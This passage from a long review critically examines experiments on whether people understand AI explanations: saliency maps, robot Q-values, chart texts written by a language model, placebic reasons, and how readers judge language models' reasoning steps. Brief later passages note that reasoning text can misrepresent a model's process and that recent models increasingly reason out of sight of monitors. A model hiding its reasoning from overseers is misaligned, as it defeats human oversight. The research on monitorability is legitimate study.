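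The 78 people who reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness, found the task harder and were less confident than the other participants, but they were about equally accurate. Labarta and colleagues conclude that colours affect how people experience an explanation but not how well they perform with it. However, almost everyone performed at chance, so a visual impairment could not have made them less accurate.

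They also report that the Cividis colour scheme widened the gap in confidence. This finding is doubtful because its p-values would make sense only if the groups had been about a quarter of the stated size. With groups that small, the difference between the colour schemes could be due to chance.

The study measured the three stages indirectly. It used effort ratings to measure how well people could see the highlights, and confidence ratings to measure how well they had read them. But people can be confident about a highlight they have misread, as many were about the disease-risk importance chart. A more direct test would ask people to point to the highlighted region, say what the colour means, and predict what the model would do if that region changed.

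### Real models and other kinds of error

Baer and colleagues found that worse highlights make an AI harder to predict. This probably holds for data other than their curves, but the percentages may not. They measured a highlight's correctness by its overlap with a known region, while researchers more often test real highlights by removing the marked parts of the data. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, 2025) compared both approaches on trained classifiers and similar artificial curves, and the two can disagree about the same highlight. A highlighting method that scores 85% on another measure may therefore be better or worse for users than Baer and colleagues' highlights with 85% overlap.

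An experiment with a real image classifier also suggests caution about such scores. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) showed 166 graduates in information technology highlights made by one of three methods and asked them to estimate the classifier's accuracy for each kind of image. The estimates were most accurate with Grad-CAM, which also did best in Zhang, Yang and Li's experiment with a human expert. They were off by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with 20 for guided backpropagation and 21 for LIME. But guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven mathematical measures of quality.

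With some measures of faithfulness, people's estimates were even worse for images whose highlights scored better. This happened with one common measure in the group that used LIME, for instance. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the three methods, so ratings would not have identified the best one either. However, the differences in people's estimates were small, and the methods produce highlights that look very different. Grad-CAM colours whole areas, while guided backpropagation mostly traces edges. Kares and colleagues' results therefore can't show how much correctness matters by itself, which Baer and colleagues could test by using artificial curves.

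Real highlights can also be wrong in ways the experiment did not include. A shifted highlight still covers part of the right place. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some methods produce highlights that don't depend on the model or its training data. The paper compares these to edge detection, which outlines the objects in any image without a model. Such a highlight could look more sensible than a correct one, so people who judge by appearance might prefer it.

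Errors that follow a pattern might affect people differently from random ones. Baer and colleagues shifted their highlights to the left or right at random. If the highlights had always been 9 points too far to the right, people might have learned from the feedback to look slightly to the left. Without feedback, which most users of real systems rarely get, they might have learned a consistent but false rule.

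Baer and colleagues also simplified the task by having a single bump decide each class, while real models usually combine many pieces of evidence. Their results may therefore overstate how well highlights work in practice, since fewer than half of the participants mastered even this simple rule with perfect highlights. Two other experiments tested highlights on real image classifiers. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that highlights taught people about some of the features a model was sensitive to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which had 1,150 participants, found that the benefit varied widely between three tasks. According to Müller's review, highlights helped people notice a model's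 bias and learn how it told similar leaves apart, but did not help them understand why it confused two species of fox.

The simulated AI was also never wrong, so a highlight that was correct about the AI was also correct about the curve. With a real model, a highlight can correctly show what the model relied on even when the model relied on the wrong thing. For example, a classifier might identify images by their captions. A faithful highlight would then mark the caption, and people could mistake the model's error for an error in the highlight. Baer and colleagues suggest a future experiment that varies model errors and highlight errors separately.

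In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used highlights to judge which of two things mattered more to a model, such as the object in an image or its caption. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

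## Numbers and plain-language text added to explanations

People tend to rate an AI system more highly when it comes with numbers or a written explanation. The experiments below suggest that their content is only part of the reason. People gave systems credit for numbers they couldn't interpret and for explanations that contained no information, and many barely read the text. Technical training helped less than one might hope.

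### Three robots that made the same moves

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, asked people to imagine being stranded on another planet, where three robots had to bring them food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. People watched videos of each robot succeeding and failing. All three robots made exactly the same moves, which came from the same algorithm, and differed only in the messages they displayed:

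- Robot A gave reasons for its moves in everyday language.
- Robot B announced each move, for example "I will move right".
- Robot C showed unlabelled numbers.

The numbers were Q-values, the algorithm's estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring. The algorithm always picks the move with the highest value. Q-values don't show why one move is better than another, and nobody told the participants what the numbers were or which move each one belonged to.

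One group was made up of 96 undergraduates taking an AI course, and the other of online participants with no knowledge of programming or AI. The later conference version, *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), reports 83 online participants, but the 2021 version reports 53, although the results tables are the same. The larger number is probably right, because both versions report that 46% of this group were women, which is possible with 83 people but not with 53.

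Participants ranked the robots on five scales, with no ties allowed, and explained each ranking in writing. The table shows the order in each group. "Level" means the difference was not significant.

| Scale | AI students | People without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Reasons, moves, numbers | Reasons and moves level, then numbers |
| Confidence that the robot can do its task | Reasons, then moves and numbers level | Reasons and moves level, then numbers |
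| Intelligence | Reasons, numbers, moves | All level |
| Friendliness | Reasons, moves, numbers | Reasons, moves, numbers |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | Reasons, then moves and numbers level | Reasons and moves level, then numbers |

The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announced moves but considered the robot with the numbers more intelligent. Many took the numbers as a sign of logic or a working algorithm. They also expected to find faults in the robot using the numbers, even when they admitted that they couldn't interpret them yet. Some people without an AI background were impressed because they couldn't understand the output. One wrote, "Because I could not understand" it, "I deemed it to be intelligent". Others associated numbers with precision.

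Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers. The evidence is better for the students. Since the robots behaved identically, the right answer on intelligence was a tie, which the survey didn't allow. People who recognized the tie would have had to rank the robots at random. Random rankings would not have produced the students' clear preference for numbers over announced moves, but they would have produced a result much like the other group's, which ranked all three robots about equally. The claim about that group therefore rests mainly on written comments, and the paper doesn't report how many people made them.

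The students were also partly right. If the numbers had been labeled, anyone could have predicted the robot's next move by picking the highest one, and so scored perfectly on a forward simulation test. But the students were wrong to give the robot credit before they knew what the numbers meant, and to expect a ranking of the moves to explain why the algorithm had ranked them that way.

The written reasons were much less closely connected to the algorithm. A separate program, trained on explanations written by people, produced reasons that a human might plausibly have given for the same moves. Participants still treated the text as showing what the robot was thinking. In the 2021 version, Ehsan and colleagues quote students who thought that the robot "had a complex thought process" and that it must be very intelligent to talk as it did. Its messages included the joke "I'm not just winning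 at life, I'm biwinning!" People in both groups felt that it had a personality, and many wanted it to succeed. The other two robots chose their moves in the same way, so none of this was evidence about how this robot chose its own.

Across all five scales, the odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times as high for the robot that gave reasons as for the robot that announced its moves, and 2.66 times as high for the announcing robot as for the robot that showed numbers. People therefore ranked the robot with numbers last, although its display was the only one that came from the algorithm's own calculations. That is understandable because the numbers were unlabelled, but it shows that these rankings are weak evidence of faithfulness. They don't show what people understood either, because nobody had to predict a move.

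It is also uncertain how much of the difference between the groups came from AI training. The groups were similar in age and education, but the students all came from one university course and the others from an online work platform, so they may have differed in other ways.

### Text about charts, written by a language model

Language models can now write a plain-language text to go with almost any chart. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 128 people saw explanations of seven models, which did tasks such as estimating credit risk, forecasting bike rentals and finding faulty circuit boards. Each person rated every explanation twice, once with the chart or image alone and once with a text beside it. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the texts from a picture of each chart and some facts about the model being explained.

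Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose by 0.35, from 3.61 without the text to 3.96 with it. It rose in all seven cases, by between 0.19 and 0.53 points. Trust in the model's prediction, rated on the same scale, rose by 0.26 from 3.76.

The study did not test people's understanding, so its results show that people felt they understood the models better, but not whether they did. The researchers acknowledge that logical-sounding text may have created an illusion of understanding, and they leave objective tests to future work. Ratings can rise while test scores hardly change, as happened with John-Mathews's Shapley chart.

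The researchers also found that nearly all of the gain in trust (0.24 of the 0.26 points) was associated with the gain in perceived understanding. They take this as evidence that people trusted the predictions more because they felt they understood the models better. But the same people gave both ratings at the same time, so a good general impression of the text could have raised both.

The texts also gave people other reasons to trust the predictions. The language model was instructed to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, and the text about circuit boards stated that heatmaps had helped inspectors detect 93% of defects instead of 82%. A person could read that sentence and trust the prediction more without understanding the heatmap any better.

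That text was nearly 200 words long, but people spent only about 5% longer on pages with a text than on pages without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps the text saved them time in working out the chart, or perhaps many of them skimmed it.

People who reported using explainable AI tools less often gained more from the texts, so the texts may help those who most need it. However, 59% of the sample said they used such tools at least weekly. That is surprisingly high for ordinary users, and some may have been thinking of chatbots.

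### Reasons that contain no information

The study compared charts with text to charts without it, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the content of the text. Text with no useful content might have raised the ratings too.

A well-known experiment in social psychology suggests that even a nearly empty reason can persuade people to grant a small request. Ellen Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only a few copies to make, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said that she had to make copies.

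Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with a diet app. They called such empty reasons placebic, after the placebo in medicine. Thirty people used a mock-up of the app to choose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read that the app used the details to calculate calorie and nutritional needs, and saw how certain each recommendation was.

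| Number of people out of 10 who... | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the recommended salad for lunch | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Most people with placebic explanations felt they understood how the app worked, although they had learned nothing about it. With ten people per group, the difference between 8 and 6 could easily be due to chance, and even the difference in salad choices could be (p = 0.09 by Fisher's exact test). The difference in trust between people with no explanation and people with a placebic one is much harder to explain by chance (p = 0.005 by the same test).

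One of the placebic explanations had some content, because it promised that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise rather than to wording that merely sounded like a reason.

People don't accept every poor explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's guesses about which Eurovision songs had won, and participants tended towards their own intuitive choices. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) used images and found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. People can see immediately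 that a highlight on an irrelevant part of a picture is wrong, but a sentence about what "the algorithm" needs gives them nothing to disagree with. They may also have firmer opinions about songs than about an app's calorie calculations.

Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers compare real explanations with placebic ones as well as with no explanation. In the study of chart texts, this could have meant adding a third version of each page, with a fluent paragraph that contained no information about the chart.

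### How long people look

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some saw only the suggestion. The others also saw which facts about the student had influenced it most, shown as either highlights in the data table, a bar chart or a text.

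People spent less than five seconds on this second step in 44.8% of cases. That figure probably includes people who had no explanation to look at, so the share was probably lower among those who did. But the researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation asking people to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who saw it did not follow it.

The 87% were not necessarily careless. Spillner and colleagues later judged that they had hidden the instruction too well. They had put it in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everybody's first choice, and people generally spent only about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. Quick decisions were no less accurate than slow ones, perhaps because people were quick when the case was easy. People can reasonably choose not to study an explanation for a conclusion they have already reached, but then they won't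 notice when the AI is right for a bad reason.

The format of the explanation mattered more when the AI disagreed with people. Compared with no explanation, a text raised the odds that people would switch to the AI's answer by a factor of 6.5, and a bar chart raised them by a factor of 4.9. These estimates are rough, and the true figure for texts could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22. People also spent the most time on the texts, about four times as long as people with no explanation spent on the AI's suggestion.

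People without AI experience who read a text switched to the AI's answer in 77% of cases when the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73% of cases when the reverse was true. So the text persuaded them but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience did better with texts, switching in 51% of cases when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong. With bar charts, however, they switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong (59%) than when it was right (53%). Spillner and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences for significance, and some may be based on few cases.

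### Data scientists who explain problems away

All of Eiband and colleagues' participants had an IT background, and the students in Ehsan and colleagues' study were learning about the kind of algorithm that moved the robots. Even so, empty reasons or unexplained numbers swayed both groups. People who work with models every day may be more careful.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company. Each used one of two popular explanation tools to explore a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One tool was SHAP, and the other drew charts of a generalized additive model (GAM), which is easier to plot because it is additive, like the loan formula.

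The researchers had planted or prepared six common problems for participants to notice. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as might happen when someone fills in missing ages with the average. The charts then showed a spike in predicted income at exactly that age. Only 4 of the 11 noticed a problem, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. One of the others said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

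On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The charts accurately displayed the spike, but people used them to justify what the model did instead of questioning it. Some also trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available, which is no evidence about a particular model.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the real charts, while the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and about as willing to put the model into use. Roughly two-thirds of all respondents rated the model's readiness for use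 above neutral.

Few people could explain the numbers on the charts. Only 5.6% accurately described what the scores on the axis meant for charts of a single prediction, and 1.9% did for the other two types of chart. Around half had no correct idea, and many of these mistook the scores for the model's predictions. The standard was strict, since just repeating the axis label did not count as accurate, but a data scientist who mistakes a contribution for a prediction will misread the whole chart.

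People with more machine learning experience were better at simple reading questions, such as which feature was third most important, and less willing to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the model and the explanations were reasonable, though these correlations were weak (−0.27 and −0.17). People read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts and found them less effort to read.

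People's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance more closely here than in most of the other experiments. Those who were more confident that they understood the charts tended to score higher on the reading questions, with a correlation of 0.49. But these questions tested whether people could find information on a chart, which is easier than knowing what the scores mean or noticing that something is wrong with the model.

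The study had no group that looked for the problems without an explanation tool, so it can't show that the tools made data scientists less careful. It shows only that the tools did not make them careful enough.

### What a useful text would contain

Text can still explain what a chart means and what it doesn't show, which charts do badly on their own. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, the text about circuit boards did this in one sentence, explaining that the heatmap shows where the model detected an anomaly but "not why it occurred or which defect type it is". The language model hadn't been instructed to state limits, so it included this sentence by luck. Some evidence suggests that such sentences work. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment with 316 people, a chatbot's warnings about what a chart couldn't show raised test scores.

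For the loan example's 70/30 chart, a text of this kind might read: "Income has more weight than debts in this model. The chart does not show whether higher debts help or hurt, or which of the two mattered more in your case." This would take about ten seconds to read.

Where the text appears probably matters too. Kaur and colleagues gave participants tutorials that explained the scores, but few people seem to have absorbed them. A sentence beside the chart is harder to miss. For numbers like the robot's Q-values, Ehsan and colleagues propose explaining what the numbers can and cannot do. They also propose showing people without an AI background examples of incomprehensible numbers that are gibberish, so that people stop taking obscure numbers as a sign of intelligence. They did not test either idea.

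Text from a language model also adds a risk. The chart may misrepresent the AI model, and the language model may then describe the chart incorrectly. A person who needs the text to understand the chart will find it hard to notice the second mistake.

An experiment could separate these effects by giving people the same chart with one of three texts of equal length: a placebic text that explains nothing, a text that explains what the chart means, or a text that also states the chart's limits. Everyone would rate their understanding and then answer questions, including some that can't be answered from the chart. Any rise in ratings with the placebic text would come from the mere presence of text, and the test scores would show whether the other two texts taught people anything.

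## Which steps of a language model's reasoning text people think mattered

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked 80 people which earlier sentence in a language model's reasoning text a later sentence depended on. The participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have scored 25%. This is good evidence that people can't tell which sentences steer a model's next sentence, but much weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

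### Deleting one sentence at a time

Levy and colleagues call each sentence of a reasoning text a step. To find out whether a later step depends on an earlier one, they delete the earlier step, keep all the others, and let the model write the later step again. If the new sentence means something different, they count the deleted step as influential. In symbols:

sₖ → sₜ if and only if M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁ without sₖ), for k < t − 1

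Here q is the problem, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the steps in order. The researchers delete step sₖ, and sₜ is a later step, called the "target step". M(…) is the next sentence the model writes after reading the text in the brackets. The sign ≉ means two sentences differ in meaning, and the arrow means the target step depends on step k.

The condition k < t − 1 excludes the step right before the target. This makes sense because if the researchers deleted that step, the model would be in the same position as when it first wrote the step, and would write it again. But the exclusion removes the step that readers may consider most relevant. In a problem about a dance class, for example, one target step is that 16 divided by 4 is 4. The researchers can't ask about the step before it, which is that 25% is the same as a quarter.

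The model always produced its most likely next word, so the sentence could not change by chance. Another language model then rated the similarity of the old and new sentences out of 10. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and ignored those in between. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and found no mistakes.

### Three sprints, three times a week

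In the paper's main example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the total distance (540 metres). After six steps, it writes the target step: "Each sprint is 60 meters." Readers choose between four of the earlier steps:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a summary of the problem, including the length of each sprint
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
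- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

They also get a hint showing how the target step would begin if the influential step were missing: "So first, maybe I should find".

The right answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the 60 metres. When B is missing, the model can still get the length of a sprint from the problem, which the researchers never delete. When C is missing, the model stops listing facts and starts looking for something to calculate. It would probably still have reached 540 metres, but the test doesn't check this.

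### How people scored

The 50 questions came from 30 reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote for 15 school mathematics problems. Both models solved all 15. The wrong options were randomly chosen from steps whose deletion had made no difference. All participants spoke English as their first language, had at least a bachelor's degree, and could earn a bonus for a high score.

Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. The average, 29.0%, was reliably above guessing, but only by two correct answers in 50.

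The most popular answer to each question was right slightly more often than the average participant. Across all 50 questions, it was right 40% of the time, which luck would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.01). It was no more accurate on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer. There it was also right 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions), and 10 right answers out of 25 could still be luck (p ≈ 0.07).

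Background made no detectable difference. People with a master's degree scored 29% and people with a bachelor's degree 28%. Those who already knew about reasoning text scored 29%, and those who didn't, a group of only 12, scored 30%. Using AI more often didn't go with higher scores, and neither did expecting to do well (a correlation of −0.09). But when most scores are close to guessing, there is little difference in skill for people to predict.

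People typically spent 44 seconds on a question, and answers that took longer were no more accurate. Levy and colleagues conclude that thinking harder doesn't help, but people may have spent longer on the harder questions, which would hide any benefit.

The only large difference was between the two models. People got 29% of the questions right overall, but 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and only 20.9% for Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing. People who score below chance must be using some rule that often leads them away from the right answer, such as looking for the step with the relevant facts.

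Levy and colleagues call the failure universal because nobody scored above 50% overall, but some people were clearly better than others at the DeepSeek-R1 questions. Individual scores on those questions had a standard deviation of 16.6 percentage points, while luck alone would produce about 10. None of the measured background factors explains the differences.

The difference is highly significant (p < 0.001), but that is not enough to conclude that DeepSeek-R1 generally writes text that is easier to follow. The analysis accounts for differences between people but not between questions. Each model had only about 25 questions, so a few on which nearly everyone chose the same wrong answer could explain much of the gap.

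### What the deletion test detects

Levy and colleagues published eight of the questions on which most people agreed. The table summarizes the four that most people got wrong.

| Problem | Target step | Most popular answer | Influential step | What the model wrote without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 16 glasses | "Wait, is that right?" | The discounted glass costs $3 | "Okay, let's see." | The start of a final answer |
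| Interrupted download | Does Carla lose her progress? | She has to restart from the beginning | A plan to break the problem into parts | A plan to break it down step by step |
| House renovation | A 100% increase is doubling | A 100% increase would double the value | The repairs raised the value by 150% | A remark about 150% of the original value |
| Sheep in three cities | Charleston has 4 × 20 sheep | Charleston has four times as many as Seattle | Seattle has 20 sheep | A plan to find Charleston's number first |

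Most of the popular answers would be sensible if participants had been asked which step the target follows from. For example, someone would wonder whether Carla loses her progress because she has to restart the download. But the instructions asked which deletion would make the AI write a significantly different step, so by that standard the participants were wrong. They were never asked which steps followed from which, so the test can't distinguish a reader who misunderstood the argument from one who understood it but failed to predict the next sentence.

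In the download problem, the model wrote almost the same sentence again after it was deleted. The target step changed only because this sentence took its place, and Carla's progress might well have come up one sentence later. The researchers excluded the step right before the target because of this problem, but the exclusion doesn't fully solve it. The model also seems to have restated the deleted material in two of the four questions that most people got right. In those two, the hint repeated several words from the correct option, so people could have found the answer by matching words.

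Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that models often write an idea again after someone removes it from their reasoning text. They therefore regenerated the rest of the text many times and measured a step's effect only in the versions where its content did not return. They also argue that a single text is not enough to establish cause and effect, because the model could have written many others.

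Always choosing the most likely word makes the deletion test more sensitive to trivial changes. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 51% and 49% to two possible next sentences. Deleting a filler phrase could reverse their order, and the test would count the phrase as influential. Deleting an important fact could reduce the probability of the original sentence from 95% to 55%, but the test would find no influence. Levy and colleagues' method rules out chance as a cause of the change, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

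Changing a sentence in the reasoning also doesn't necessarily change the solution. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine models on problems that all nine could solve. For example, they inserted a false fact or replaced a step with an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. The models usually still reached the right answer, especially the larger ones. None of these changes was a simple deletion, but a model that can recover from an unrelated paragraph can probably also recover from losing a sentence like "Okay, let's see."

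But removing filler can do harm. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning, expressions of doubt such as "wait" became rarer and accuracy fell. Phrases that readers skip may help a model notice its mistakes. So Levy and colleagues could be right that people overlook steps that matter, even if their test can't show which steps matter for the answer.

### Facts that appear more than once

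The test can also miss real dependence. In the sprint example, the problem and step B both give the length of a sprint, so deleting B changes nothing, even though the model may have used it. Similarly, if two witnesses give the same evidence, a court could reach the same verdict if it lost either witness, but not if it lost both.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, test each reasoning step twice. They slightly change the numbers in the step and measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer drops, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step that matters only in the second test is redundant, but the model can still use it. Each step's score is the average size of the two effects.

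Many steps had almost no effect in either test. On a standard set of mathematics problems, this was true of over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B, both newer than the models in Levy and colleagues' study. Redundancy therefore can't explain all the steps that seem to do nothing. These shares may be somewhat too high, because the researchers made the model answer immediately after each step, so an intermediate result that becomes useful only several steps later could be counted as having almost no effect.

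### Whether the text contains the answer

Nobody seems to have repeated Levy and colleagues' test with other people or newer models. The closest follow-up used language models as the readers. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by how much it changed the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer:

importance = P(same answer, given the text up to and including the step) − P(same answer, given the text before the step)

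Researchers estimated each probability by having the model finish the text 50 times. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, and the two steps look about equally important in the text. The first, about the problem setup, had no effect. The second, about the position of a point, raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Language models that read the texts were poor at identifying the important steps. The best one scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training the models for the task helped. They then reached about half of this maximum on solutions with a wrong answer, but only 10–20% on solutions with a right answer.

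Levy and colleagues took all their questions from problems that the models had solved correctly. If importance is just as hard to judge from those texts, their participants may have failed because the texts don't contain the information, not because of how people read. This is only suggestive, because Du and colleagues measured something different. Giving the same 50 questions to several language models, including the two that wrote the texts, would test this directly.

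Du and colleagues also found that solutions to easy problems, including those in the set Levy and colleagues used, were less likely to contain any step that mattered to the answer. A model that can already solve a problem will reach the answer almost regardless of what it writes. In the deletion test, many steps in such texts may still affect the next sentence, but few of them will have affected the answer.

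The original study also didn't run its test on reasoning written by people. Levy and colleagues would need that comparison to support their conclusion that reasoning models are "a new kind of language-users" that follow very different rules from humans. Someone solving the sprint problem on paper might also continue differently if "let me break this down" were removed from their notes, and readers might be just as bad at predicting how. The low scores could therefore reflect how hard it is to predict any writer's next sentence.

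### What readers need to know

Levy and colleagues' central claim is that readers can't understand reasoning text as the model's process without identifying which steps influence which. If readers get these links wrong, the conclusions they draw from them about the process may also be wrong.

The claim holds for readers who want to know how the model produced its text, sentence by sentence. People failed by that standard, at least with these two models and easy mathematics. But most readers want to know how the model got its answer, which doesn't require predicting its next sentence. Someone who reads about James's sprints and concludes that the model multiplied 3 by 3 by 60 could be right and still get the study's question wrong.

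Whether such a reader is right depends on whether the model uses the steps as it appears to. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), by the three original researchers and a new co-author, argues that we shouldn't assume so. It compares the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The person would write whatever helped them continue, which might be in a private code and would leave out much of the work. For example, the numbers 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 are all needed to calculate 42, the next number in the sequence, but they don't show how to calculate it.

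This argument shows that a readable text could mislead, not that it usually does. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) provides some evidence that models can use the steps they write. The researchers changed a small model's internal representation of a step it had written, and predicted the new final answer it would give if it was using the step's content. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed as predicted in 78% of 851 cases, compared with about 10% when they made the change at a random position. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B used its steps less reliably, and its answer changed as predicted in about 55% of cases. The problems required the model to combine several facts in sequence, so the steps may have been more useful there than in problems it could solve without intermediate steps.

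The same study found that editing the text measures the model's dependence on its steps less accurately than changing the internal representation does. Text edits changed the answer in 88% of cases and overstated this dependence most on the easiest problems, by about 20 percentage points. Levy and colleagues deleted text instead of editing it, but they also used easy problems.

The necessary condition holds only in a weaker form: to understand how a model reached its answer, readers have to know which facts and calculations the answer depended on. Levy and colleagues didn't test this. A fairer test would use harder problems, delete steps whose removal changes the final answer, and keep the deleted content from reappearing. It would also ask people separately which steps follow from others and which steps the model relied on.

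People might not do well on that test either. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) interviewed people about finding errors in reasoning text. Some checked the plan, some looked for key assumptions, and others watched for repetition. Several couldn't trace conclusions back to their premises when the text contained corrections or branches, though a clearer layout might help. Levy and colleagues' participants probably had less trouble following the argument than readers of longer texts would, because reasoning text about school mathematics is fairly tidy.

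Even a reader who makes no mistakes can learn only from what the model writes down. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

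## Reasoning shown as plans, subproblems or plain steps

A language model can present its reasoning as a list of steps, a plan it then carries out, or a series of smaller questions. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six such formats with 50 students. Slightly more students chose plans than plain steps as the most helpful format, but students were much better at locating planted errors in plain steps than in plans. They did nearly as well with subproblems as with plain steps.

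People may read a model's reasoning to check whether its answer is right or to understand how the model reached it. Any sound argument is enough for checking an answer, whoever wrote it, but understanding the model requires text that accurately reflects how it reached the answer. Most of the experiments below tested only how well people check answers, although several also asked people how well they understood the model.

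### One problem in six formats

One of Lim and colleagues' prompts contains a short example problem. Elsa has 5 apples, and Anna has 2 more than Elsa. How many do they have together? In the six formats, the solution might look like this:

- *Direct answer*: 12.
- *Plain steps*: Anna has 5 + 2 = 7 apples. Together they have 5 + 7 = 12.
- *Vote*: The model solves the problem five times in plain steps and gives the most common answer.
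- *Plan*: First find how many apples Anna has, then add Elsa's. Carrying this out, 5 + 2 = 7 and 5 + 7 = 12.
- *Subproblems*: How many apples does Anna have? 5 + 2 = 7. How many do they have together? 5 + 7 = 12.
- *Template*: When one amount depends on another, work out the unknown amount and then add the two. Here, 5 + 2 = 7 and 5 + 7 = 12.

Researchers usually call plain steps a chain of thought. They developed most of these formats to help models get more answers right, not to make the reasoning easier for people to read.

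### How the students checked the reasoning

GPT-5 wrote all the solutions. Lim and colleagues kept 27 problems that it had solved correctly in every format: nine in school arithmetic, nine factual questions that require combining several pieces of information, and nine short puzzles about logic, dates or language. The solutions were short, averaging 3.8 steps.

The students came from courses taught by the principal investigator. Each student worked on three problems of one kind and saw each problem in all six formats, in random order. For one problem they answered questions about the structure of the reasoning, for another they looked for errors, and for the third they rated their trust.

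For the error task, Lim and colleagues planted one error in each of 42 solutions, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. The solutions covered three arithmetic problems and three puzzles in all six formats, and three factual questions in only the subproblem and template formats, where they could change a fact without altering the background material.

The table shows the main results. "Faulty step found" counts only students who named a particular step. A false alarm is when a student looking at a correct solution named a faulty step or answered "I cannot determine". The last two columns are average ratings from 1 to 5, and a higher number in the last column means less intention to check.

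| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Faulty step found | False alarms | Would rely on it | Would not check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| Plain steps | 11 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 4.04 | 2.44 |
| Vote | 0 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 3.37 | 2.30 |
| Plan | 13 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 3.88 | 2.64 |
| Subproblems | 11 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 3.52 | 2.46 |
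| Template | 7 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 3.54 | 2.48 |

The other five students saw no difference in helpfulness. The vote format has higher counts because each student judged three of its solutions.

**Finding errors.** Students noticed that something was wrong in 92–96% of the faulty solutions, whatever the format. This probably overstates how well they would do with a single solution, because they saw the same problem six times, with errors in only some versions, and could compare them.

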